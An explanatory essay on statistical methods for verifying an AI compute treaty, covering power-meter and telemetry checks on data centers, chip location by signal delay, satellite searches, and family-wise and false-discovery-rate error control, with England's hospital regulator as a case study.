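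New hardware causes systematic errors. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to one type of data-center chip and tested it on another, it stayed above 90% accuracy. Classifiers fitted to consumer chips often fell below 50% on data-center chips, which is worse than chance. Including the new chip in the fitting data solved the problem for ordinary workloads. A treaty body would therefore have to get recordings from each new chip type before operators installed it in large numbers, or accept a period of unreliable flags.

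Kimpson's results show that a verifier's actual false alarm rate may differ from its target. He set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a calibration recording would exceed it. The table shows that the rates on the test day were about 8 times lower than that when the chip was generating text and 50 times lower when it was idle. A rate below the target is harmless, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the rate won't be above it.

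A verifier who tries to stop false alarms can also ruin the check. The monitor that was fitted without recordings of idle chips raised alarms through nearly the whole idle period. Kimpson tried the obvious fix, adding idle recordings to the data that set the threshold, and the alarms stopped. But the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, all of which the properly fitted monitor had caught. An operator who complains about false alarms may be asking for this same change, knowingly or not.

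The verifier can test for the fault by checking whether the monitor flags known training. The working version flagged all of it and the blinded version flagged 0.17%. Kimpson also added training to the calibration recording, as a dishonest operator might. Eighteen windows (90 seconds) of training were enough to hide a run that shared the chip with declared inference. The test missed this tampering because the monitor still flagged nearly all of the known training.

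A classifier could also use network traffic. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, but so do chips that run a model too large for any one of them. An innocent inference site might therefore look like a training site. Cankaya considers the overall split between training and inference too coarse to verify most rules and would instead use network records to identify individual jobs.

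### Locating chips by signal delay

A chip that answers a server quickly can't be far from it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a declared site is 300 kilometers from a server, the answer takes at least 3 milliseconds, and perhaps 5 in practice, since cables don't run straight and equipment adds delay. If the treaty sets a limit of 8 milliseconds, a chip that passes must be within 800 kilometers.

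Network congestion could delay an answer from a compliant site past the time limit. The server can guard against this false alarm by sending the signal 100 times and keeping the fastest answer, because congestion only adds delay. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being slowed, the chance that all 100 were slowed would be negligible.

A cut cable is harder to deal with because it can delay every answer at once. If traffic takes a longer route for a month, all 100 answers are late, and so are those from every other chip in the building. Sites that depend on the same cable would all fail on the same day. The check's error rate therefore depends on the network around each site, and a rate measured in one country is a poor guide to the rate in another. Rahman and Tajdari describe research on locating chips as still working to establish that it's feasible.

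### Searching for undeclared sites

People searching for hidden data centers have to examine a great many ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use the results of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to judge what satellite searches could find. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis.

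The limit is attributed to cooling. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through tall cooling towers or large chiller plants. The chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and such towers look odd beside so small a building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest.

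A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false flags in a search of a million. The 1% is an assumption, since the results that Koopmanschap and Barten report concern data centers that the classifier missed. If ten hidden data centers stood among the million buildings and the classifier found all ten, about one flag in a thousand would be real. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each flag would need some 1,700 hours, roughly a working year. To cut the false flags to ten, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only 1 in 100,000 ordinary buildings.

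Searching for smaller sites causes many more false alarms, because ordinary buildings have the same kinds of cooling equipment. A 1-megawatt site typically uses air-cooled chillers, and 3% of American commercial buildings have a central chiller. A 0.1-megawatt site fits in a shipping container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of commercial buildings have. Among a million buildings with this mix of equipment, a search based on cooling equipment alone would produce about 30,000 false alarms for 1-megawatt sites and 430,000 for 0.1-megawatt sites.

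Electricity records provide a second clue because data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. If an independent power check also had a 1% error rate, it would reduce the 10,000 false flags to 100. But some buildings will cause false alarms in both checks. Cryptocurrency mines, for instance, run computers around the clock and need cooling too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Refrigerated stores, telephone exchanges and factories that never stop also draw power steadily.

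These errors come from features of the buildings, so a repeat search a month later would flag mostly the same buildings. Ten years of monthly searches of the million buildings would therefore produce far fewer than 1.2 million new cases (120 searches times 10,000). Analysts could clear a building once and put it on a list. But a cleared building would then be a good place to hide chips, so they would have to recheck the buildings on the list occasionally.

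### How many clean trials it takes

As stated earlier, after n trials with no false alarms, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher.

The strictest false-alarm rate in the reference example, 4.3 in ten million, gives the treaty a 5% chance of any false flag in ten years. Demonstrating that rate takes about seven million trials without a false alarm (3 divided by 0.00000043), or more than 580 years at 12,000 checks a year. A year of clean monthly checks at all 1,000 sites would only show that the rate is below 0.025%, which still allows 30 false flags in ten years.

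A single false flag during the test raises the requirement from seven million trials to about 11 million. A check that meets the standard can still easily fail the test. If its true false-flag rate is half the permitted one, it has only a 22% chance of getting through seven million trials without a false flag, and if its rate is a tenth of the permitted one, the chance is 74%. Engineers would have to build a check with a rate several times lower than the treaty permits to be reasonably sure of proving that it complies.

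The experiments so far are much smaller than this. Karvonen and colleagues' test data for their most difficult model contain enough honest tokens for only about 125 separate batches of 10,000 tokens. Even if the verifier cleared every batch, the true false-alarm rate could still be 2.4%, above the 1% at which they report their results. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had no false alarms in 1,000 honest streams per model, but they drew all 1,000 from the same 250 answers, so their result doesn't support the rate below 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would suggest.

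Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues rely on a proof that caps the chance of any false alarm at 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the model, chips, software and mix of questions stay the same as during calibration. To allow for small samples, they assume that a kind of mismatch that never occurred in 125 calibration answers might still occur in up to 5.6% of honest answers. The proof doesn't cover software updates, so the verifier would have to calibrate again after each one.

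Another shortcut is to fit a curve to the readings and extrapolate to rates too small to observe, but this can go badly wrong. For one of Karvonen and colleagues' models, the token gaps from honest runs had a standard deviation of 0.04. If the gaps followed a Gaussian curve, one token in 100,000 would exceed about 0.17. Between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 did, so the extrapolation understates the rate by a factor of 10 to 100. Averages over many tokens follow the curve more closely, but the fit is worst for the rare, extreme values that a very strict threshold depends on.

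Raising a flag only when two different checks both fail looks more promising. If the checks are a power reading and a re-run, and their errors are independent, each can have a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.065% and the combined rate will still meet the target of 4.3 in ten million. Showing this takes around 4,600 clean trials per check. But the errors may not be independent. If a common cause, such as a faulty software update, made both checks fail at a compliant site once in 100,000 months, the combined rate would be more than 20 times too high. To show from trials alone that common causes keep the combined rate below the target, the parties would again need about seven million clean trials.

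None of the power and telemetry experiments monitored an entire data center. Kimpson used a single H200 and one small model, Gargiulo and Kulp also measured a single H200, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines held eight GPUs. A site with 20,000 chips runs many jobs at once on hardware of different ages, and the operator changes the software while the monitors are running. The parties could learn how often such a site sets off false alarms by monitoring a few dozen volunteer sites for a year before any treaty obligation depended on the result.

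## Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A treaty could promise at most a 5% chance of any false flag in ten years if every site complies. That 5% is the error budget, the total false-alarm risk the parties accept, and they have to turn it into a limit for each of the 120,000 checks. Statisticians call the rules for doing this family-wise error control. A good rule has to work whichever sites comply. If it worked only when all 1,000 complied, one cheating site could leave the other 999 without protection from false flags.

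### Equal shares for every check

The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% budget equally among the m checks. The treaty body flags a site only if its p-value is at or below 5%/m, which is 4.2 in ten million for 120,000 checks.

In *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, Holm (1979) bases the proof of the rule on Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The sum counts a month with two false flags twice, so it can be too high but never too low. The inequality holds however the errors are related, so the rule works even for meters that share firmware. Dunn (1961), in *Multiple Comparisons Among Means*, likewise needed to know only how each test behaved by itself. She thought the method was so simple that someone must have used it before, but she couldn't find where.

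The sum is exact only if two false flags never happen together. Goeman and Solari (2010) identify this as the worst case in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*. When errors coincide, the rule is stricter than necessary. In the firmware example, 300 sites always fail in the same month, so their 36,000 checks amount to only 120 separate chances of a false flag. The real chance of any false flag in ten years is about 3.5%.

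The other classic rule, the Šidák correction, assumes independent errors and solves 1 − (1 − α)^m = 5% for α, which gives 4.3 in ten million. Šidák (1967), in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that this limit also keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% when the errors are Gaussian and correlated, provided that the check flags readings that are either too high or too low. The power meter check flags only high readings. For that case Šidák cites a result by David Slepian, which gives the same guarantee if no two meters have negatively correlated errors.

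Negative correlation could arise if two meters share one building's supply and the software sometimes assigns current to the wrong one, so that one reads high when the other reads low. Šidák's threshold on the power meter is only a hundredth of a megawatt lower than Bonferroni's, which is very little to gain for taking that risk, so a treaty may as well use Bonferroni.

### Holm's step-down procedure

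Holm found a way to catch more violations than Bonferroni with the same 5% guarantee and no extra assumptions. The treaty body sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and it stops at the first p-value that is above its limit. Here are five sites in one month, with a budget of 5% for the five checks together:

| Site | Reading above declared power | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Šidák limit | Holm limit |
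|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 MW | 0.2% | 1% | 1.02% | 1% |
| B | 4.6 MW | 1.1% | 1% | 1.02% | 1.25% |
| C | 4.3 MW | 1.6% | 1% | 1.02% | 1.67% |
| D | 3.8 MW | 2.9% | 1% | 1.02% | 2.5% |
| E | 0.5 MW | 40% | 1% | 1.02% | 5%, not reached |

With no correction, the treaty body would flag A, B, C and D, since all four have p-values below 5%. The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections flag only A. Holm's procedure flags A, B and C, then stops at D.

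To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose that three of the five sites comply. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all three have p-values above 5%/3. In that case, the procedure can flag at most the two violators before it reaches a compliant site. The limit is then 5%/3 or lower, so the compliant site passes and the procedure stops. The same reasoning works for any number of compliant sites.

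Holm calculated how much his procedure gains over Bonferroni's in an example with ten tests. Four of the hypotheses were true, four were wrong by six standard deviations and two were wrong by three. On the power meter, those errors would correspond to 12 and 6 hidden megawatts. Bonferroni's procedure caught both of the smaller violations 43.9% of the time, and Holm's caught both 56.5% of the time.

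Holm's procedure improves much on Bonferroni only when there are many obvious violators, and a treaty should have few. If ten of the 1,000 sites cheated blatantly in one month, the limit for the others would rise by only about 1%. The procedure also has a diplomatic drawback. Site B might be flagged just because site A had an even worse reading, and if A is in another country, B's government may object that B should be judged only on its own reading. Holm thought people should use his procedure wherever they use Bonferroni. For a treaty, I think a fixed limit that every operator knows in advance is probably better than one that is 1% looser.

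### Larger shares for the largest clusters

The shares can be unequal. Holm also proved a weighted version, in which each hypothesis gets a share of the budget proportional to its importance. The parties could use it to watch the largest clusters more closely, as long as they fix the weights before they see any readings.

Suppose the 100 largest sites get half of the 5% and the other 900 share the rest. With the same power meter, the threshold falls from 9.9 to 9.2 megawatts at the large sites and rises to 10.1 at the small ones. A hidden load would have to be 11.8 megawatts at a large site and 12.6 at a small one to have a 90% chance of detection, compared with 12.4 under equal shares. Detection improves more at the large sites than it worsens at the small ones, but both changes are small.

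A better meter would help more than dividing the false-alarm budget differently. If the meter's error grows with the size of the site, the error at a 500-megawatt site has a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and giving every site an equal share of the budget would allow about 62 megawatts to go undetected more than 10% of the time. That is enough to power some 44,000 chips. Giving the large sites half of the budget lowers the figure only to about 59 megawatts.

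### State, then site, then chip

Another refinement arranges the checks in a tree. The treaty body first tests whether a state as a whole complies. It examines the state's sites only if the state fails, and the chips at a site only if that site fails. Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, devised a procedure of this kind to find which of many variables affect an outcome. In the basic version that Goeman and Solari describe, each test's share of the budget is proportional to the number of bottom-level items beneath it in the tree.

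Take a single month with a budget of 5%, and two states with 500 sites each and 20,000 chips per site. (Over ten years, 5% a month would allow about six months with a false flag, so a real treaty would need a smaller monthly budget.)

| Level | Number of tests if all are opened | Limit for each test | Threshold in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| Site | 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 |
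| Chip | 20 million | 2.5 in a billion | 5.85 |

The chance of any false alarm stays within 5%, even though each of the three levels uses 5%, because of the order of the tests. If a state complies, the treaty body can wrongly flag one of its sites only after wrongly flagging the state. *Pre-analysis protocol for an observational study on the effects of adolescent sports* (2022) explains, for a similar tree, that further mistakes below a false rejection can't raise the chance of making at least one. If the state is in violation, flagging it is correct, and the limits for its compliant sites add up to at most the state's 2.5%.

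The sites therefore have the same limit as they would under Bonferroni with no state test, so adding the state test does not make the site tests stricter. This fits Meinshausen's finding that the procedure is about as powerful as Holm's at the finest level and much more powerful at coarser ones. *Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking* (2020) notes that the procedure is valid under any dependence and passes the budget down the tree by a rule fixed in advance. A treaty needs both properties, the second because letting analysts steer the tests would invite suspicion.

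One option for the state test is to add up the discrepancies at all 500 sites. If the meters err independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 45 megawatts, and the state fails if the total reaches about 88 megawatts. Suppose that 150 sites each hide 1 megawatt, enough in total to power about 107,000 chips. The state test has a 92% chance of detecting this, while separate tests of each site have only a 5% chance of flagging any of the 150.

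But a single site that hides 12 megawatts hardly moves the state's total. The state would fail in only about 5% of months, and in the other months the treaty body would never look at the site. The parties could instead let a state fail for either a high total or one site with a very high reading, with half of its 2.5% for each. The chance of catching the 150 sites would then fall to about 87%. A single site could hide 10.7 megawatts with a 10% chance of escape, compared with 10.3 if the treaty body tested only the sites.

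The total is also very sensitive to small errors that all the meters share. If every meter in the state read 0.2 megawatts too high, the total would be 100 megawatts too high, and a compliant state would fail in about 60% of months.

### The price in detection

According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, how often a test catches a real violation depends on the kind of test, the amount of data, the size of the violation and α. Parties that lower α must change one of the other three to keep the same detection rate.

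Lowering α from 1% to about 4 in ten million raises the threshold from 2.33 to 4.93 standard deviations. To be detected 90% of the time, a violation must be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, so that only a tenth of the readings fall below it. On the power meter, the smallest violation that can be detected this reliably becomes 1.7 times as large, growing from 7.2 to 12.4 megawatts, or from about 5,200 hidden chips to about 8,900.

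The parties could instead collect more data for each check. Averaging n independent readings divides the error by the square root of n, so reducing it by a factor of 1.7 takes about three times as many readings (1.7² ≈ 3). Dunn used the same squared ratio to convert the widths of confidence intervals into numbers of observations. For example, a site could have three independent meters. The parties could also average readings over three months, but that would work only against a violation that lasted all three months, and the flag would come later.

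Considering that the new α is about 24,000 times smaller, the price is low. The reason is the shape of the Gaussian curve, which falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the center in standard deviations. Going from one to two standard deviations makes a false flag 7 times rarer, but going from four to five makes it 110 times rarer. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to the budget divided by m and solving for z gives

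z ≈ √(2 ln(m / budget))

The threshold therefore grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of checks. For 120,000 checks and a 5% budget the formula gives 5.4, about 10% too high, because it leaves out a smaller factor. The exact values are:

| Checks that share a 5% budget | Threshold, in standard deviations | Violation for 90% detection, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
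| 1 | 1.64 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 (every site, one month) | 3.89 | 5.2 |
| 120,000 (every site, ten years) | 4.93 | 6.2 |
| 12 million | 5.76 | 7.0 |
| 74 billion (all 20.2 million chips in the world stock, daily, ten years) | 7.09 | 8.4 |

Even with a daily check of all 20.2 million chips, the smallest violation with a 90% chance of detection is only about a third larger than with 120,000 checks.

### Where the low price disappears

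These figures assume Gaussian noise centered on the true value. If 50 of the 1,000 meters read 2 megawatts too high, the compliant sites that use them fail about 100 times as often as the strict limit allows. The chance of at least one false flag in ten years rises from 5% to about 26%. Tripling the data lowers the threshold, so those 50 meters would then cause about four false flags in ten years.

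Noise with heavy tails, in which extreme errors are more common than under a Gaussian curve, does even more damage. Suppose the meter's errors still have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts but follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. With the 1% threshold, the meter would flag a compliant site in 1.5% of months instead of 1%, a difference the parties might never notice. With the strict threshold, it would flag compliant sites about 1,700 times as often as planned, and the treaty body would have about 85 false flags in ten years. As the last section showed, the parties have almost no way to measure such small rates in advance.

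Parties that know the tails are heavy can raise the threshold to allow for it, but they have to raise it a lot. In this distribution, making a false flag 1,000 times rarer multiplies the threshold by about four. Dunn's tables show the effect for checks that flag errors in either direction, with a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm. With Gaussian noise of known size, going from 2 checks to 250 raises the threshold from 2.24 standard deviations to 3.72. If the inspectors have to estimate the standard deviation from only six readings, the same increase in checks raises the threshold from 3.17 to 9.68.

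If the power meter's standard deviation is estimated from six readings, 120,000 checks would require a threshold of about 30 standard deviations, or 59 megawatts at a site that declares 100. Taking more calibration readings is an easy remedy. With 121 readings, Dunn's threshold for 250 checks is 3.83 standard deviations, close to the Gaussian value. But more readings don't help if the meter's own errors have heavy tails, for instance because a sensor occasionally sticks.

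### Strict limits for accusations, looser ones for flags

Holm controlled the chance of any false rejection because researchers want to claim each of their discoveries safely. A formal accusation is a claim of this kind. A single false accusation can cause a member to leave the treaty, so the parties have good reason to limit the chance of making even one.

The limit has to cover every check the treaty body could have picked its case from. If the body picks the worst of 120,000 readings and judges it as though it were the only one, it will almost always find a reason to accuse someone.

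The treaty body can meet the strict standard with far fewer extra readings if it collects more evidence only on flagged sites. Suppose each site has a second, independent meter, and the treaty body opens its record for the same month only after the first meter has raised a flag at the 1% threshold. If every site complies, it would open about 1,200 of these records in ten years, compared with 240,000 extra readings if it tripled the data for every check. To keep the chance of any false accusation at 5%, the second test needs an α of 5%/1,200, or about 4 in 100,000. A site that hides 10 megawatts would fail both tests 85% of the time, while a single reading with the strict threshold would catch it only 53% of the time. For this to work, the second meter must not share the first one's faults.

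The strict threshold is a poor choice for automatic flags. The check would catch a hidden 6 megawatts in only 3% of months, compared with 75% at an α of 1%. A violator who ran the extra equipment for three months would have a 92% chance of escaping every check, instead of 2%, so a clean record would be weak evidence of compliance. The strict threshold would prevent only about ten false flags a month, which saves a day or two of work if each one takes an analyst an hour to review.

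## Limiting the share of alarms that are false

Analysts review every flag before the treaty body sends an inquiry, so the body can tolerate some false flags if most flags are real. The parties could therefore limit the share of flags that are false, instead of the chance of any false flag. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) showed how to do this in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, and researchers in genetics and brain imaging now use their method widely.

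### The false discovery rate

If a month's checks raise R flags and V of them are false, the false share is V/R. Benjamini and Hochberg count the share as zero when there are no flags. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many repetitions of the same month, including those without flags.

If every site complies, even one flag makes the false share 100%, so no method could keep the share below 10% in every month that has a flag. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore limit the average over all months, counting months without flags as zero. So a false discovery rate of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of the flags in a given month are false.

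A rough estimate of the false share is the number of flags expected from chance alone, divided by the number raised. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) applies this reasoning to HealthGrades, an American system for rating hospitals. HealthGrades gives one star or five stars to any hospital outside the central 90% of the range expected by chance. Chance would put 5% of hospitals at each end, but HealthGrades reported 10% to 15%, so luck may explain between a third and a half of these ratings.

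### One month with a 10% limit

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses this estimate to choose a threshold. The treaty body ranks the month's m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th smallest a limit of i × q/m, where q is the highest false discovery rate the parties accept. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that site and every site ranked before it.

Here are the five smallest p-values from one month of the reference example, with q at 10%. All the other p-values are above their limits.

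| Rank | Reading above declared power | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | False flags expected if the threshold were here | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 MW | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 2 | 7.2 MW | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.1 MW | 0.00021 | 0.0003 | 0.21 | 7% |
| 4 | 6.8 MW | 0.00035 | 0.0004 | 0.35 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 6.2 MW | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 18% |

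The procedure flags four sites. With the same 10% for the month, the Bonferroni correction gives every site a limit of 0.0001 and flags only the first. The last two columns show why the limits rise. With a threshold at the fourth p-value, 1,000 compliant sites would produce 0.35 false flags on average, so the estimated share of false flags among the four is 8.8%. Including the fifth site would raise this estimate to 18%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure always flags the most sites possible while keeping the estimate at or below q.

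The procedure can flag a site whose p-value is above its own limit. If the second p-value rose to 0.00021, it would be above its limit of 0.0002, but the treaty body would still flag all four sites because the fourth p-value would be within its own limit.

The procedure's advantage over Bonferroni grows as violations become more common. If 50 of the 1,000 sites each hid 6 megawatts, the procedure would catch about 31 of them in a month and falsely flag about three other sites, while Bonferroni would catch about 12. If only one site hid 6 megawatts, either method would catch it in about a quarter of months. The second case is the usual one for a treaty that most parties keep.

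### What the guarantee requires

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the false discovery rate is at most q multiplied by the share of sites that comply. Their proof assumes that the errors at compliant sites are independent of one another and of the readings at violating sites. The readings at violating sites can depend on one another in any way, so the bound still holds if a state coordinates its cheating.

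In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended the proof to some kinds of positive dependence. Their result covers the power meters if the errors are Gaussian and no two meters have negatively correlated errors. For arbitrary dependence, they divide q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

which grows roughly like the logarithm of m. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, call such a correction "a small logarithmic inflation". At 1,000 sites the sum is about 7.5, which is not small for a treaty. The limits in the table would fall to 0.000013, 0.000027, 0.000040 and so on, and the procedure would flag nobody.

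Bonferroni also works under any dependence, and it flags one site in the same month. The corrected limits are looser than Bonferroni's only from the eighth rank down, so the correction is worth using only if the parties expect at least eight flags a month. In the example with 50 violators, the corrected procedure would catch about 15, compared with 31 without the correction and 12 under Bonferroni. Parties who expect few violations but don't trust their assumptions about dependence should use Bonferroni.

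### When every party complies

If every site complies, every flag is false. The false share is then 100% in a month with any flags and zero in a month without them, so its average (the false discovery rate) equals the probability of at least one false flag (the family-wise error rate), as Benjamini and Hochberg point out. Using the procedure every month with a 10% limit would produce false flags in about 12 of the 120 months in a decade, and most decades would have between 6 and 18 such months.

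The number of false flags would also be low. Finner and Roters (2002), in *Multiple hypotheses testing and expected number of type I. errors*, found that when all hypotheses are true and the p-values are independent, the expected number of false rejections stays below a small bound however many hypotheses there are. With a 10% limit, the expected number is about 0.12 a month, or 15 in ten years, compared with 1,200 in ten years at a fixed α of 1%.

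But the chance of a decade without any false flag would still be only about three in a million. To hold the chance of any false flag in ten years to 5%, the treaty body would need a monthly q of about 0.04%. The threshold for the first site in the ranking would then be about 4.9 standard deviations, nearly the same as under Bonferroni, and the procedure would lose its advantage.

A few violations don't bring the share of false flags down to 10% either. Suppose that in 12 of the 120 months one site hides 12 megawatts, which the procedure almost always catches. Over the decade, the treaty body would raise about 12 real flags and 16 false ones, so 57% of its flags would be false. The false discovery rate would still be about 10% in each month, because the many months without flags count as having a false share of zero. A negotiator who promises a parliament that "only one alarm in ten will be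 false" would be badly wrong. The next section covers methods that apply a limit to the whole sequence of months.

These figures assume accurate meters. If 50 of the 1,000 meters read 2 megawatts too high, compliant sites would cause a false flag in about 30 of the decade's 120 months instead of 12.

Dependence changes the number of false flags much more than the number of months that have one. Finner and Roters found that the expected number of false rejections "behaves completely differently" when the tests are dependent. In the firmware example, a fault pushes 300 compliant sites past the 1% threshold in one month out of a hundred. The 300th site in the ranking has a limit of 3%, so the procedure flags all 300, and the looser limit also catches about 23 of the other 700. An average decade would have about 400 false flags instead of 15. The false discovery rate stays below 10% because the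 fault is rare and a month with 323 false flags counts the same toward that rate as a month with one.

Biologists have run into the same problem. Chakri warns in *FDR correction can sometimes lie to you!*, a forum post summarising a 2025 paper by their own group, that the correction can occasionally produce thousands of "significant" findings in a study with no real effect, because the measurements depend on one another. A treaty body therefore can't treat a low false discovery rate as evidence of violations at 300 sites flagged in the same month.

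### Trivial discrepancies loosen the limit for everyone

A site's limit depends on how many other sites the procedure flags. Benjamini and Hochberg's own example shows this effect, although they present it as an advantage. In a trial with 421 heart attack patients, researchers compared 15 outcomes between two clot-dissolving treatments. With a 5% limit, Bonferroni supports three differences, in allergic reactions and bleeding. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also supports a fourth, a lower death rate, because its p-value of 0.0095 is within the limit of 0.013 for the fourth rank. Without the three differences in side effects, the limit for the same p-value would have been 0.0033, and the procedure wouldn't have supported the difference in deaths.

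In a treaty, the easy findings could be real but unimportant. Suppose 100 operators each forget to declare a new cooling plant that draws 12 megawatts. Their sites draw more power than they declared, so the flags count as correct even though nobody has hidden a chip. The procedure flags nearly all of these sites, which raises the limit for every other site from 0.0001 to about 0.011 and lowers the threshold on the power meter from 7.4 to 4.6 megawatts.

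About ten compliant sites a month would then get false flags. If nobody corrected the declarations, that would add up to 1,200 in ten years, as many as the fixed 1% threshold produces. Only 9% of flags would be false, so the method would work as promised. The looser threshold would also raise the chance of detecting a lone site hiding 6 megawatts from 25% to 76%. But a government whose sites had accurate declarations could reasonably object that it was facing more inquiries because other governments' operators were careless.

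A state could deliberately file a hundred sloppy declarations to get the other side's compliant sites flagged, then complain about the treaty body's false alarms. Adding sites that always pass has the opposite effect, but a much weaker one. If a state registered 1,000 extra sites that never failed, the limits would halve, which would raise the threshold for the first site by only about a third of a megawatt.

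Frane, in an article on researchers who don't adjust for multiple tests, cites Finner and Roters among others for the general conclusion that controlling the false discovery rate is not an adequate substitute for family-wise control. A treaty body could reduce the problem by ranking each state's sites separately, so that a state's careless declarations would loosen the limits only for its own sites. But two states with 10% limits would then have a 19% chance of at least one false flag between them each month, or about 23 months with a false flag in ten years.

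### England's hospital regulator

England's health care regulator used false discovery rates to monitor many institutions at once, and later switched to a fixed threshold. In 2007 the regulator, then the Healthcare Commission, began following up signs of unusually high death rates in hospitals. The Care Quality Commission took over this work in 2009. Spiegelhalter and his colleagues, several of whom worked for the regulator, describe the system.

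The regulator sorted patients into about 1,200 groups by condition and by whether their admission was planned or an emergency. It monitored deaths in each group at each of 160 acute trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals. That makes almost 200,000 series of death counts, although the regulator pooled some groups that had few patients.

For each series, it compared the number of deaths with the number expected and expressed the difference in standard deviations, z. It kept a running total, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), adding 2 × (z − 1) for each new period and resetting the total to zero whenever it would have gone below zero. A hospital that is two standard deviations above expectation every quarter adds 2 each time, so its total reaches 6 after three quarters. Earlier researchers had suggested an alert at 3 and an alarm at 5.

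Spiegelhalter and colleagues rejected family-wise error control because they expected many hospitals to have real differences. They preferred to convert each running total into a p-value and limit the false discovery rate to 10%. This made the p-value threshold change with the data, which the regulator found hard to justify to a general audience. The threshold was usually near 0.001, so the regulator fixed it at that value.

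The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. If 10% were false, that would be about three, which is what a p-value threshold of 0.001 would produce from 3,000 independent series. The same threshold would produce 200 false alerts from 200,000 independent series. Either the pooling greatly reduced the number of series, or the p-values were too high, or the alerts depended on one another in ways that make this calculation unreliable. The 10% was therefore a design target, and the published counts don't confirm that the system met it.

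Analysts checked each alert for errors in the records and for differences between patients that the calculation had missed. Between August 2007 and July 2008 there were 85 alerts, and the regulator took up 42 of them with the hospitals. It first asked for more information, which often explained the alert. In 2009–2010, about 30% of the alerts the regulator handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. The other 70% weren't necessarily false in the statistical sense, since a death rate can be truly high for an innocent reason.

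The case of Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in central England, shows the danger of accepting innocent explanations too easily. From mid-2007 the trust set off alerts for several conditions, which it repeatedly blamed on the way it coded its records. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and many organisational failures.

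The regulator also had to deal with real but unimportant differences. Large hospitals treat so many patients that tiny differences become statistically significant, and no adjustment fully accounts for how ill the patients are. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore widened the null hypothesis by adding the ordinary variation between hospitals to the measurement error, so that a hospital had to differ from the average by more than hospitals usually do. Before estimating that variation, they pulled the most extreme results at both ends toward the middle, so that the worst hospitals wouldn't make the tolerance too wide.

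A treaty body could do the same with its power meters. If the true power use of compliant sites varied around their declarations with a standard deviation of 1.5 megawatts, the combined standard deviation would be 2.5 megawatts instead of 2. The 1% threshold would rise from 4.7 to 5.8 megawatts, and the chance of catching a hidden 6 megawatts would fall from 75% to 53%. Operators would also have a reason to declare their power use less accurately, because more variation would give everyone more room to hide chips.

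The regulator's other statistical tools have a mixed record. An earlier program combined many indicators to choose which trusts to inspect. It sent inspectors to the 10% of trusts with the highest estimated risk and to a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors found wrong declarations of compliance with a standard at a rate of 26% in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group. The ranking doubled the rate of useful findings, but the random sample showed that it also missed many problems.

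A later tool, Intelligent Monitoring, did worse. A research team compared its risk scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors gave the same hospitals, and found that the scores didn't predict the ratings. *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, an article from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, describes the team's presentation to an OECD working party as a warning about the challenges of statistical surveillance. The result shows that a regulator needs inspections to find out whether its ranking means anything, but it concerns a combined score, so it doesn't show that the mortality alerts were useless.

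### Where the method fits

Benjamini and Hochberg list screening among the uses of their method. A laboratory that tests many chemicals as possible drugs wants plenty of candidates, but too many false leads would burden the next stage of testing. Analysts who decide which flags to investigate have the same problem.

Analysts could use the estimated false share to rank the sites. In the example month, an analyst with time for four sites would review the top four in the table. One with more time would also review the fifth, knowing that this raises the estimated false share to 18%. The estimate is an average and can be far too low when violations are rare, so the treaty body should correct it with the results of past reviews. Inspecting a random sample of unflagged sites, as England's regulator did, would show what the ranking misses.

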